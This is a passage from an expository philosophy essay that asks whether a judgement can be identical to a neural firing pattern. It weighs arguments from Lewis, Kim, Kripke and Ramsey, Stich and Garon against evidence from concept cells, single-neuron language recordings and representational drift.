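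The second premise is hard to establish. If the role is only "caused by rightward motion and causes a look to the right", both activity in MT and activity in the neurons that drive the eye muscles fill it. We have to describe the role more fully to exclude these. The viewer can also express her judgement by speaking or pointing, and she can remember it or take it back. If the LIP signals in the monkey experiments are commitments to particular eye movements, they don't fill that fuller role. Lewis wrote that we are "far from establishing positively" that neural states fill the roles of experiences, and he relied on there being no other physical candidates.

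The conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. Lewis distinguished the state that fills the role from the attribute of being in *some* state that fills it. Similarly, blue was the colour of his socks, but calling something blue doesn't mean that it matches his socks. He argued that the state that fills the role in a given sort of creature is neural. He did not show that what all people who judge "right" have in common is a kind of firing. This is restricted type identity. The restriction is already present in the words "for these locks", and Lewis later relied on it in his reply to Putnam.

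### What would a separate judgement do?

Jaegwon Kim's causal argument does not depend on defining judgements by their causes and effects. Suppose the viewer looks to the right.

1. Her judgement caused her eyes to move.
2. The movement had a sufficient physical cause: the muscles contracted because certain neurons fired, those neurons fired because others did, and so on back.
3. The movement did not have two separate sufficient causes, like a man hit by two bullets at once, each of them fatal.
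4. So her judgement was not something separate from the physical cause.

As *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism* describes it, the problem for a separate mental cause is that the physical cause is already enough, so the mental cause seems to have nothing left to cause.

A dualist can reject the first premise and become an epiphenomenalist. But then the viewer's judgement that the dots were moving right never causes her to say "right", and an epiphenomenalist's belief in epiphenomenalism never causes him to defend it. Rejecting the second premise is less strange. It means that somewhere between the eye and the answer, neurons do something that no physical cause fully explains. Lewis called this ordinary kind of dualism "a worthy opponent" because it could be refuted. Nobody has traced the complete chain of causes behind a single judgement, and stimulating MT shows only that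 neural events influence the answer, not that they are enough to produce it. The support for the second premise comes more generally from the record of physical explanation in the rest of biology.

Kim used the argument mainly against non-reductive physicalists, who hold that neural states realise judgements but that the property of judging is not a neural property. Kim concluded, in Mendola's summary (*Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, 2022), that if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical properties.

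If her judgement is the burst of firing, there is only one cause, but on Kim's account of events this token identity requires type identity. Kim took an event to be an object's having a property at a time, so her judging and her firing are one event only if judging and firing are one property. Davidson individuated events differently, so he could accept token identity without type identity. He still faced the question of whether the burst moves her eyes because it is a judgement or only because of its electrical properties.

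The comparison with two bullets is open to challenge. Either bullet could have missed while the other hit, but if the firing realises the judgement, the two are not independent. Similarly, a baseball and the atoms that make it up both break a window, but they are not independent causes. The philosopher Trenton Merricks applied the causal reasoning to baseballs and concluded that there are none. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that a thing and what realises it can both cause an effect without causing it twice over. This reply is not available to a dualist who thinks that only a law of nature joins the judgement to the firing, because on that view they are two things, each of which could exist without the other. The causal argument is therefore a better argument against dualism than it is for type identity.

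Kim thought that to reduce a mental property, we first define it as having some property or other that does a certain causal job, and then find out what does the job. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim (2005) argued that beliefs and desires can be reduced but felt qualities can't, except for their similarities and differences. On this view, a judgement about dots is easier to reduce than the look of the dots. According to a review of Kim's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he held that felt qualities have no such definition and so have no effects. Kim's position almost reverses that of Place, who thought that experiences were brain processes and that beliefs were not inner processes at all.

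### From correlation to identity

Suppose experimenters found a kind of firing that occurred when, and only when, the viewer judged "right". One common reason for identifying the judgement with that firing is that this would explain the correlation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) gives the example of Superman and Clark Kent, whose appearances correlate strongly. This is unsurprising if they are the same man, but looks like a brute fact if they are not.

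Kim attacked this reasoning in a chapter called *Explanatory Arguments for Type Physicalism and Why They Don't Work*. Let $J$ stand for the judgement and $N$ for the firing. The fact to explain is that one occurs exactly when the other does:

$$J \text{ occurs} \leftrightarrow N \text{ occurs}.$$

If $J = N$, we may write $N$ in place of $J$, which gives

$$N \text{ occurs} \leftrightarrow N \text{ occurs}.$$

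This is a truth of logic and needs no explanation. On Kim's view, the identity lets us describe one fact in two ways, but it does not explain why two things go together. *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, a paper in French on the same inference, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Either the correlations are trivial and there is nothing to explain, or the identities are brute facts, like the dualist's laws. The paper concludes that an identity theorist does better to start from the fact that mental states have physical effects.

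Kim is right about the logic, but Smart's argument can still hold. Smart needed the identity only to make a separate law unnecessary, not to explain the correlation. Identities also aren't brute in quite the way that laws are. It makes sense to ask why the tides follow the moon, but not why lightning is itself. We can still reasonably ask why anyone should believe that lightning is an electrical discharge.

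McCauley and Bechtel (2001) argue in *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory* that researchers normally assume an identity early, rather than inferring it from correlations they have already collected. They use it to decide what to look for and keep it if the research goes well.

Their main example is vision. In the nineteenth century most researchers placed visual processing in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, while David Ferrier placed it further forward, in the angular gyrus. New bullets used in the Russo-Japanese War left some soldiers blind in only part of the visual field. Tatsuji Inouye compared the blind areas with the wounds and mapped the visual field onto the occipital lobe, which helped settle the dispute. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later recorded from single cells there. They found by accident that the cells responded to bars of light, and realized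 that this region did only a small part of visual processing. Semir Zeki looked for the rest and found cells in area V4 that responded to wavelength and cells in area MT that responded to particular directions of motion. By 1994 researchers had identified at least 33 visual areas.

The original claim, that the occipital region was *the* centre for vision, was wrong. But researchers did not give up looking for identities. They replaced it with more precise ones, and psychologists used the results to propose new theories of perception. McCauley and Bechtel point out that researchers propose an identity precisely because the two descriptions do not yet match. If the processing of colour is activity in V4, then anything they learn about one should hold of the other, so damage to V4 should disturb colour vision in specific ways. (They note that the role of V4 in colour was itself in dispute.)

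In 1966 Kim objected that no conceivable observation could support an identity without equally supporting the matching correlation. McCauley and Bechtel accept this, but say Kim overlooks how researchers use identities. A sceptic will reply that a useful assumption may still be false, and that a dualist could run the same experiments by assuming that mind and brain correspond in every detail.

Identifying a judgement with a burst of firing is a much stronger assumption than correlating the two. If we know only that the judgement occurs whenever the burst does, nothing follows about how long the judgement lasts. But if the judgement is the burst, it lasts exactly as long and has all the same causes and effects. A dualist can get the same predictions by adding separate correlations for duration, causes and effects, while the identity theorist gets them all from one claim. The usefulness of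 identities in research therefore gives some support to Smart's appeal to simplicity, because it shows what researchers can predict from the simpler theory.

The history of vision research still supports fairly coarse identities, such as that the processing of motion is activity in visual area MT. But nothing in that research picks out a firing pattern that is the judgement "right" rather than "left".

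### Could the firing occur without the judgement?

Smart discussed the objection that he could imagine turning to stone and still having aches and images. He answered that he could also imagine lightning not being electrical. Like Place, he thought the identity was contingent, meaning it was true but might have been false.

In the early 1970s Saul Kripke argued that identities are never contingent in this way. Everything is necessarily identical with itself. So if $a$ is $b$, Leibniz's law implies that $b$ shares $a$'s property of being necessarily identical with $a$. Writing $\Box$ for "necessarily":

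$$\Box(a=a), \quad\text{so}\quad a=b \;\rightarrow\; \Box(a=b).$$

If "$a = b$" is true, it is necessarily true when "$a$" and "$b$" are what Kripke called rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible situation. Polger explains in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* that Smart and his contemporaries called the identity of sensations with brain processes contingent because they assumed that any necessary truth could be known without observation. Kripke rejected that assumption. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, but given that it is, nothing else could have been water.

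We can seem to imagine water being something other than H2O. Kripke argued that we are then imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Similarly, someone who seems to imagine molecular motion without heat is imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat. We can also seem to imagine a brain process without pain, or pain without the brain process, but here he thought the explanation failed. Anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, so we can't be mistaking something else for it. If pain and the brain process really could occur separately, the link between them is not necessary, so they are not identical.

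Polger reports that most physicalists are not persuaded by the argument. Many deny that we can learn what is possible from what we can imagine. Others say the argument is circular, since anyone who thinks pain is necessarily a brain process already denies that either could exist without the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart suggested that an identity theorist could say that a pain might exist without being felt as pain. If being conscious of a pain consists in the brain monitoring its own states, the pain might occur without the monitoring.

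Treating the identity as necessary has a drawback, which Polger openly accepts. If sensations are brain processes in every possible situation, then non-physical sensations are impossible and dualism could not have been true. Chalmers and Frank Jackson argue that even if the identity is necessary, nobody could work it out from the physical facts alone, which they think leaves the theory close to property dualism. Polger replies that the demand for such a derivation relies on an old view of scientific reduction that philosophers of science have good reason to reject.

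Kripke's argument relies on there being no difference between pain and what feels like pain, so it has less force against the claim that a judgement is a firing pattern. Something can feel like a judgement without being one. Suppose the viewer has an experience that feels just like deciding that the dots are moving right, but it never influences what she says, does or concludes. There is at least some reason to deny that she has judged anything. If she hasn't, an identity theorist can say that when we seem to imagine judgement without firing, we are imagining something that only feels like judgement. Kripke explained the apparent possibility of water without H2O in the same way.

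On Lewis's account, the argument may not apply, because "the state that fills this role" is not a rigid designator. It picks out one state in this viewer but could have picked out another, just as "the colour of Lewis's socks" could have picked out green. So it is contingent that her judgement is this kind of firing, even though the firing is necessarily itself. Polger thinks that anyone who replies this way has given up strict identity for functionalism, the view that being in a mental state is being in some state or other that fills the right role. That is fair about the property of judging, but Lewis never claimed that this property was neural.

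The opposite possibility, firing without the judgement, is a bigger problem for type identity. Imagine that researchers keep a slice of the viewer's cortex alive in a dish and make its neurons fire exactly as they did when she judged "right". It is implausible that the slice judges anything about dots. An identity theorist can't dismiss this case as only seeming possible, because something close to it could happen. He can answer that the judgement was a larger pattern that included the rest of her brain. Or he can adopt token identity and say that the burst in her head was a judgement but need not have been one, just as the professor of anatomy is the dean but might never have become dean. Kripke would have rejected this answer for pain, since he thought that nothing that is a pain could have existed without being one. The comparison with the dean is much more natural for a judgement, which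 seems to count as one partly because of what it leads to.

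## Does it matter that a thought is spread over many neurons?

The firing that makes up the viewer's judgement must involve many cells. Steinemann and colleagues combined up to 203 neurons to follow a single decision, a small sample from one part of the cortex. Psychologists and neuroscientists call representations like this "distributed". Some philosophers have argued that if beliefs are distributed in the brain, then no brain state is the belief that Paris is in France. But the word is ambiguous, since it can mean that many cells carry a representation, that the same cells also carry other representations, or that the pattern for a thing varies with its context.

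### Spread, overlap and context

The fact that a thought is spread over many neurons does not rule out its being identical to a firing pattern. The identity theorist identifies a judgement with the whole pattern, not with the spikes taken singly. A pattern over a million cells is still one thing, just as a flash of lightning is one discharge although it involves a vast number of charges. This answers the objection that, by Leibniz's law, one judgement can't be identical to many spikes.

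The pattern also has no sharp edge, which may seem to be a problem. If a million cells carry the judgement, the same cells minus one would presumably do just as well, and nothing picks out one of these collections as the judgement. Clouds raise the same difficulty, since it is often unclear whether a droplet belongs to the cloud or to the air around it, but people don't conclude from this that a cloud is something other than droplets.

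Overlap is a separate matter. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who helped to revive research on neural networks, described a distributed representation as one in which each thing has a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1991 that the sharing of units, which he called superposition, matters more than the spread. Sharing allows a few cells to represent a lot. Ten cells that each stand for one thing can represent ten things. If each thing instead has its own set of three active cells out of the ten, they can represent

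$$\binom{10}{3}=\frac{10\cdot 9\cdot 8}{3\cdot 2\cdot 1}=120.$$

Overlap between firing patterns is a problem for identity theorists when somebody has two thoughts at once. Suppose thought P makes cells 1 and 2 fire, Q makes 3 and 4 fire, R makes 1 and 3 fire, and S makes 2 and 4 fire. A person who thinks P and Q has all four cells firing, and so does a person who thinks R and S. If thinking P were having cells 1 and 2 fire, the person who thinks R and S would also be thinking P.

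A brain could avoid this by having the thoughts at different times, or by using patterns that a weighted sum can separate. So and colleagues found signals in LIP for the end of a decision and for its direction. These signals are nearly at right angles and can vary independently. But then the judgement "right" would be only one component of the firing in LIP, not all of it.

In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky used a cup of coffee to illustrate how the pattern that represents something can depend on context. In his example, a network represents a cup with coffee in it by a set of active units, which stand for small features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour", "porcelain surface" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Removing the units that are also active for an empty cup should leave a representation of coffee. But the remaining units include "brown liquid touching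 porcelain", which has no place in the representation of a tin of ground coffee. The patterns for coffee in different settings have a family resemblance, but no one pattern occurs in all of them.

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that such shifting remainders are not parts of a thought the way words are parts of a sentence. They doubted that such a system could explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Their objection concerns the parts of thoughts, and even if Smolensky was right about the parts, the whole thought that there is coffee in the cup could still have one pattern.

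Context is a problem for type identity when it changes the firing without changing the content. If the viewer's pattern for "right" is different when the dots are green, then the same kind of judgement occurs with two kinds of firing. But if the context also changes what the person thinks, as when "bank" follows "river" rather than "savings", an identity theorist should expect the firing to change too.

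### Cells that respond to one person

In the 1960s two neuroscientists, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin, separately suggested that very few cells, or even one, might represent a familiar person. Lettvin's example, the "grandmother cell", gave the idea its name. The idea remained speculation until surgeons began placing fine electrodes in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. With the patients' consent, researchers can use the same electrodes to record from single cells.

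*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings made in this way from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Some cells fired for very different pictures of the same person or landmark, and a few also fired for the written name. The best known responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Such cells can be very selective. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes one that averaged half a spike per second and fired 45% of its spikes in response to a single picture of Stonehenge.

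Even these "concept cells" do not correspond one-to-one with concepts. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to pictures of Aniston beside Brad Pitt.

Chance provides another argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region has 100 million cells and exactly one of them responds to each person. Researchers who record from 1,000 cells while showing pictures of 100 people should then expect to find

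$$1000\times\frac{100}{100{,}000{,}000}=0.001$$

of these cells, or one in a thousand such experiments. They find them far more often than that, so a good many cells must respond to each person.

Each cell probably responds to many things, too. *Single-cell recordings* reports that cells in the region respond on average to 1–3% of the pictures shown. For somebody who can recognise 10,000 people and things, that would be 100 to 300 per cell. The true figure may be lower, because experimenters tend to choose pictures they expect the patient to know well. Magyar and Collins, in *Two-population model for medial temporal lobe neurons*, point out that nobody could directly test whether a cell responds to only one concept, because the patient would have to be shown an enormous number of other things. Their statistical model has two populations of cells, and the larger one is almost silent.

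Whether to call these cells grandmother cells is partly a matter of words. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, treats them as members of small groups and notes that Quian Quiroga does not regard them as grandmother cells in the original sense. A published commentary on that paper replies that a cell whose firing has a meaning can't belong to a group code, because in a group code only the whole pattern has meaning. This doesn't follow, because if thousands of cells fire for Aniston and for little else, an observer can learn a lot from any one of them, even though the patient's brain uses them together and losing one would make little difference.

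Even the firing of the whole group would not amount to a thought. The name "Jennifer Aniston" is neither true nor false, and firing associated with her face could be part of thinking that she is on the left, wondering whether she is, or just recognising her. The firing also leaves out much of what the patient sees, since researchers can usually infer from it which person a picture shows but not which picture it was. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, conclude that a full memory involves these cells together with others elsewhere in the cortex that represent how the person looks or sounds.

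Concept cells suggest that one component can recur in different thoughts. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues recorded hippocampal neurons while patients read short texts. Cells that had fired for a particular noun fired again when the patient reached a pronoun, such as "she", that referred to the same person.

### Cells and sentences

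Recordings of people talking come closer to whole thoughts, because sentences can be true or false. Jing Cai and colleagues recorded from the frontal and temporal cortex of eight epilepsy patients during unscripted conversations (*Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, *Nature*, June 2026). According to the NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026), neural firing just before the patients spoke predicted many properties of what they said, whatever the topic.

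*Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks* (Dolan, 2026) describes recordings from 579 neurons over 14 sessions, about 41 per session, while patients produced 10,460 words in 1,895 sentences. About 9% of the cells fired more before a certain part of speech, such as a noun or a verb. The firing of about 16% varied with how deeply a word was nested in its sentence's structure, and that of 10% with grammatical relations such as being a subject or an object. Only about 2% carried information about both grammar and meaning. The activity peaked roughly one second before the patient said the word. When the researchers fed their models randomly swapped sentences or meaningless words, the models no longer predicted the firing.

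So when a patient says that the dots are moving right, no single cell is likely to carry the whole sentence. The activity of different cells, scattered over the frontal and temporal lobes, correlates with different features of the sentence. An identity theorist can accept this fairly clear division of labour and still propose that the thought is the cells' joint activity. But firing a second before speech might reflect planning the sentence rather than thinking that it is true, and people also say things they don't believe. The same problem came up with LIP, where the activity may be a commitment to an eye movement.

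In *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, Yan and Hayden (2026) describe recordings from 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of recorded stories (7,346 words). Listening, unlike speaking, did not require the patients to plan speech. The research team sorted the responses into 13 groups and checked whether the words that drove each group most strongly were close in meaning. The words were closer than chance would predict in one group, no closer than randomly chosen words in eight, and further apart in four. The neurons were polysemantic, meaning each responded to many unrelated words.

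One of the team's measures shows how evenly a cell divides its firing among words. If $p_i$ is the share of its firing that goes to word $i$, out of $n$ words, the measure is

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i .$$

A cell that fires for only one word scores 0, and a cell that fires equally for all words scores 1. A cell that fires 4, 3, 2 and 1 spikes for four different words scores about 0.92. The hippocampal cells averaged 0.91. A cell that fired at random would score close to 1 too, so the team also measured how much information the firing carried about each word, and found more than in simulated concept cells.

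These results are good evidence of overlap, though part of that evidence depends on a statistical model. Patients can't listen to 50,000 nouns, so the team mapped each cell's preferences by using the model to predict its response to most of them. They repeated the analysis with a second model that favoured narrow preferences and got the same result.

Yan and Hayden do not think their findings rule out concept cells. Experiments with concept cells present a few familiar people or things one at a time, which may favour cells that specialise, while a story mentions thousands of things in quick succession. Yan and Hayden also suggest that overlap does little harm in practice because most of the things people talk about seldom come up together, so the confusion of P and Q with R and S would be rare.

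### What the preceding words do

Yan and Hayden's team compared three ways in which a cell's firing rate might depend on a word $w$ and its context $c$:

$$f(w),\qquad f(w)+g(c),\qquad f(w)+g(c)+h(w,c).$$

In the simplest model, a cell's firing depends only on the word. Adding $g$ lets the context raise or lower the firing for all words alike. The last term lets the context change which words the cell fires most for. The model with this term fitted best at nearly every context length tested. Without the term, about a quarter of the neurons showed no detectable response to meaning.

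Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, proposed something more specific about how earlier words have their effect. They represented each word's usual meaning by a list of numbers, $e$, and took the response to the word at position $t$ to depend on a weighted sum,

$$e_t+\sum_{k\ge 1}w_k\,e_{t-k},$$

where each weight $w_k$ says how much the word $k$ places earlier counts. After "river", the sum for "bank" moves towards water. They tested this with 356 neurons from 10 patients who heard 47 minutes of stories, and found that the responses reflected both the word itself and the words before it. The weights correlated with those they estimated, by the same method, for the language model GPT-2.

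The effects were small. In the preprint, the correlation with GPT-2's weights averaged 0.23 at best and was significant for 16% of individual words. In a check on a fifth of the test data, the effect of the preceding words was no longer significant. However, other work also suggests that the neural response to a word depends on its context. The University of Oxford's *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension* describes a hippocampal study in which neural patterns matched language models that take context into account, but not models that give each word one fixed list of numbers. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports cells in the prefrontal cortex that were selective for word meanings but did not respond to words in a fixed way.

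Experiments on people and places have found almost the opposite. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned two stories about the same person or place. Of the cells that responded to that person or place, 97% responded the same way in both stories during learning, and all did during recall. Fewer than 1% of the other cells responded to a particular person in a particular story. The researchers could tell from the firing whom a story was about but not which story. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, had patients compare pictures under different questions. Largely separate groups of cells represented the picture and the question, and only 50 neurons represented particular combinations of the two.

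The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. A person is the same person in both stories, whereas a word often contributes something different to each sentence. The firing may therefore change when, and only when, the content does, as a type identity theorist would hope. This probably doesn't explain everything, because Yan and Hayden report that individual cells changed their preferences among nouns from one story to the next in all 15 patients, and many nouns mean much the same in every story. The cell-by-cell evidence therefore counts somewhat against identifying the meaning of a noun with one fixed pattern in the hippocampus. It counts less against identifying a whole judgement with a pattern, since none of these experiments held a complete judgement constant while changing its context.

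### A network that knows that dogs have fur

The best-known argument that uses distribution to deny that beliefs exist concerns memory storage rather than neural firing. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that if certain neural network models of memory are correct, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They take no position on whether the models are correct.

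Their argument starts from everyday psychology, which they think treats each belief as a separate state with its own effects. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying about where he spent the night. We suppose there is a fact about which belief Clouseau used, even though he had both.

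Ramsey and colleagues then built a network, which they called Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They gave it sixteen propositions, ten true and six false, each coded as a string of ones and zeros. Each hidden unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights of its connections, and then squashes the total:

$$h_j=\sigma\Bigl(b_j+\sum_{i=1}^{16}w_{ji}\,x_i\Bigr).$$

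Here $x_i$ is 1 or 0, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output unit computes its value from the four hidden values in the same way. The researchers adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. When they entered "Dogs have fur", the hidden units took the values 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12.

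Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from Network A's. They concluded that neither network has a separate state for each belief, so it makes no sense to ask whether the belief that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. They also concluded that the two networks, and countless other possible networks that store the information that dogs have fur, have nothing in common that a theory of their units and weights could describe.

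### Can one belief be removed?

The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately instead of teaching Network A the new proposition. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same things. So the two networks are more like two people than like Henry before and after his nap.

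The input codes allow a more direct test:

| Proposition | Subject (units 1–8) | Predicate (units 9–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 |
| Cats have paws | 11001100 | 00110011 |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 |

Among the seventeen propositions, units 9 and 10 are on only for "Fish have eggs". For the other sixteen, the weights from these two units multiply zero and have no effect. Someone could therefore change those weights until "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden values as "Fish have legs", which Network B classifies as false. The network would then classify "Fish have eggs" as false too, while its other answers stayed the same, which is very close to what happened to Henry during his nap.

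The same method doesn't work for "Dogs have fur". Its code equals the code for "Cats have fur" plus the code for "Dogs have paws" minus the code for "Cats have paws". The total input to each hidden unit follows the same equation, so any change to the weights that preserves the hidden values for those three propositions also preserves them for "Dogs have fur". The inseparability that Ramsey and colleagues describe is therefore real in this case. It is also useful, because it allowed Network A to correctly accept "Cats have legs", which it had not been trained on. What the network had learned about other propositions fixed its response to this one.

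Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such networks might have a hidden way of storing propositions separately, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reports that Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel designed a simple distributed network that lets one add or delete a single representation. Egan also doubts that people lose beliefs strictly one at a time. Someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone, for example, presumably also forgets that he unplugged something.

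Egan's main objection is that a representation can have effects even if it is spread over the whole network, so the lack of a separate part representing a proposition doesn't show that the proposition's representation has no effects. The representation also doesn't have to count as a natural unit in the science of the level below. For example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the disease, although the chemical structure that realises the gene may be of no special interest to biochemistry. Egan concludes that everyday psychology describes what beliefs do and leaves open how the brain realises them.

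This reply answers the claim that distributed beliefs could have no effects, but the Clouseau case is harder. We want to say that his belief about the train had an effect while his belief about the hotel had none, but if the same weights store both beliefs, it is unclear what would make that true. Egan's sickle-cell example doesn't help much, because the sickle-cell gene doesn't share its molecules with another gene that might have caused the disease instead.

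### Stored beliefs and passing judgements

Ramsey and colleagues called it "singularly implausible" that the belief that dogs have fur is the hidden pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), even though that pattern is a separate state with effects on the output. Their reason was that beliefs outlast patterns of activation. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they haven't thought about it today. A person also has thousands of beliefs at the same time, while a network has at most one pattern of activation at any moment.

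Both points are right about stored beliefs, but they don't apply to the viewer's judgement about the dots. Her judgement begins when she makes up her mind and is soon over, so it doesn't have to outlast the firing. She also doesn't need to make thousands of such judgements at once, although she might make two, and then the difficulty about overlapping patterns returns. Egan makes this distinction in passing, saying that the current pattern of activation may explain the beliefs at work in a piece of behaviour, while the network's connections and learning history explain the stored ones. She sees no reason to expect a single account of both.

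Some critics suggested that a stored belief is a disposition to produce the right pattern, as sugar has a disposition to dissolve. Ramsey and colleagues replied that dispositions last long enough but are not separate from one another, since the same weights underlie all of them, so Clouseau's two beliefs would still be impossible to tell apart. This reply also concerns stored beliefs, so someone who accepts it could deny that these are separate states in the brain and still hold that each passing judgement is a burst of firing.

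However, the pattern in Network A is not quite a judgement. It appears whenever someone enters the proposition, and the output follows automatically. The network has no state that corresponds to considering whether dogs have fur without reaching a verdict. A viewer can wonder whether the dots are moving right before she decides that they are, so the pattern for her judgement would have to include something that Network A lacks.

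Ramsey and colleagues' other conclusion, that networks with the same belief need have nothing in common, does bear on judgements. If "Dogs have fur" produces one set of hidden values in Network A and a different set in Network B, then accepting that dogs have fur is not one kind of activation pattern. Restricted type identity would still hold within each network. Some of the differences would also be trivial. Swapping two hidden units in Network A, along with all their connections, changes the pattern to (75, 21, 73, 12) but leaves every answer the same. The philosopher Andy Clark replied that networks with very different weights can still group their inputs in the same way, which can be seen by comparing the distances between patterns within each network. On his view, the networks share this grouping rather than a set of hidden values.

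In Network A, "Dogs have fur" gives (21, 75, 73, 12) every time, because the network doesn't change after training. Brains are less constant, even from one second to the next.

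## Does the same judgement come with the same firing pattern each time?

If the viewer judges twice in one minute that the dots are moving right, her neurons will almost certainly fire differently the second time. Each neuron's response varies around an average from one occasion to the next. Over days or weeks, the average can also change, even when the person or animal sees and does the same things. Neuroscientists call this slower change representational drift.

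### From one trial to the next

A common statistical model treats a cortical neuron's spikes as random events that happen at some average rate. In this model, known as a Poisson process, the variance of the spike count $N$ equals its mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(N)=\operatorname{E}(N).$$

Suppose a neuron averages 9 spikes a second when the dots go right and 6 when they go left (the numbers are invented). On rightward trials, the spike count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9}=3$ and falls between 6 and 12 about three times in four. But the neuron also fires 9 or more spikes on about 15% of leftward trials. Cortical neurons are often about this irregular, so one count from one neuron doesn't reliably show which way the dots went.

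Averaging makes the responses look much more repeatable. Suppose the pattern on each trial is the sum of a part that is always the same and a part that varies independently from trial to trial. If the patterns from two single trials have a correlation of $\rho$, then the averages of two separate sets of $n$ trials have a correlation of

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.3$ and $n=20$, this comes to $6/6.7$, or about 0.90. An experimenter who compared only the averages would conclude that the brain did nearly the same thing both times, even though the patterns for any two individual judgements were rather different.

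Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, measured this kind of variation in mice walking round a maze. They used calcium imaging, in which neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. They compared each neuron's activity along the track on one lap with its average over the other laps. The correlation averaged only 0.36 across 114,802 neurons. Some of the variation must be measurement error, since the glow follows the spikes slowly and imperfectly.

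Some of the variation is shared between neurons. *Trial-by-trial variability in cortical responses exhibits scaling of spatial correlations* describes recordings from the visual and auditory cortex of awake mice. On each trial, some neurons responded more than the population as a whole and others less, and these differences were correlated across space in a way unique to that trial. If many neurons' responses vary together, a brain can't remove the variation simply by adding up the responses of more neurons.

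Some of the variation also depends on earlier events. Morcos and Harvey (2016), in *History-dependent variability in population dynamics during evidence accumulation in cortex*, studied mice that had to combine several cues as they ran through a virtual maze. Each cue or choice altered, for some seconds, how likely one pattern of activity was to follow another. So the same neurons can be in different states when two identical cues arrive. An identity theorist could reasonably say that traces of earlier events are not part of the present judgement. She would then be identifying the judgement with only part of the activity, and would need a way to separate that part from the rest.

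### Weeks of the same task

*Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which mice did something fairly close to judging. Each mouse ran through a virtual T-shaped maze whose walls were white or black at the start. After a stretch that looked the same in either case, it had to turn left if the walls had been white and right if they had been black. Five mice did this almost perfectly for weeks while the researchers imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex. In other mice, silencing this region cut performance from about 85% correct to just above chance, so activity there (or close by, since the silencing may have spread) contributes to the task.

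On any given day, the activity of about 29% of the active neurons predicted which kind of trial the mouse was on. These neurons stayed informative for the rest of the day but often not for the rest of the month. Most neurons were informative on fewer than half of the days when the researchers could identify them, and only about 2% were informative on all of those days. After several weeks, a neuron that had been informative was hardly more likely to be informative than if the neurons' roles had been shuffled at random. Only about 5% of neurons switched from preferring white-left trials to preferring black-right trials or the other way round, while many more gained or lost a preference.

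Calcium imaging measures firing only indirectly, but drift also appears when researchers record the spikes themselves. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, cemented electrodes in place in the brains of mice and followed 379 neurons in six animals for 32 days. Every eight days they presented each of several odours seven times. Within a day, the strength of the neurons' responses to the odours was very consistent, with an $R^2$ of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Between days the match got steadily worse:

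| Days between recordings | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.22 |
| 32 | 0.08 |

Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses for the whole period. The population's response to an odour can be pictured as an arrow in the space of firing patterns, and this arrow turned by a little over one degree a day. If it turned 90 degrees, the old and new patterns would be uncorrelated.

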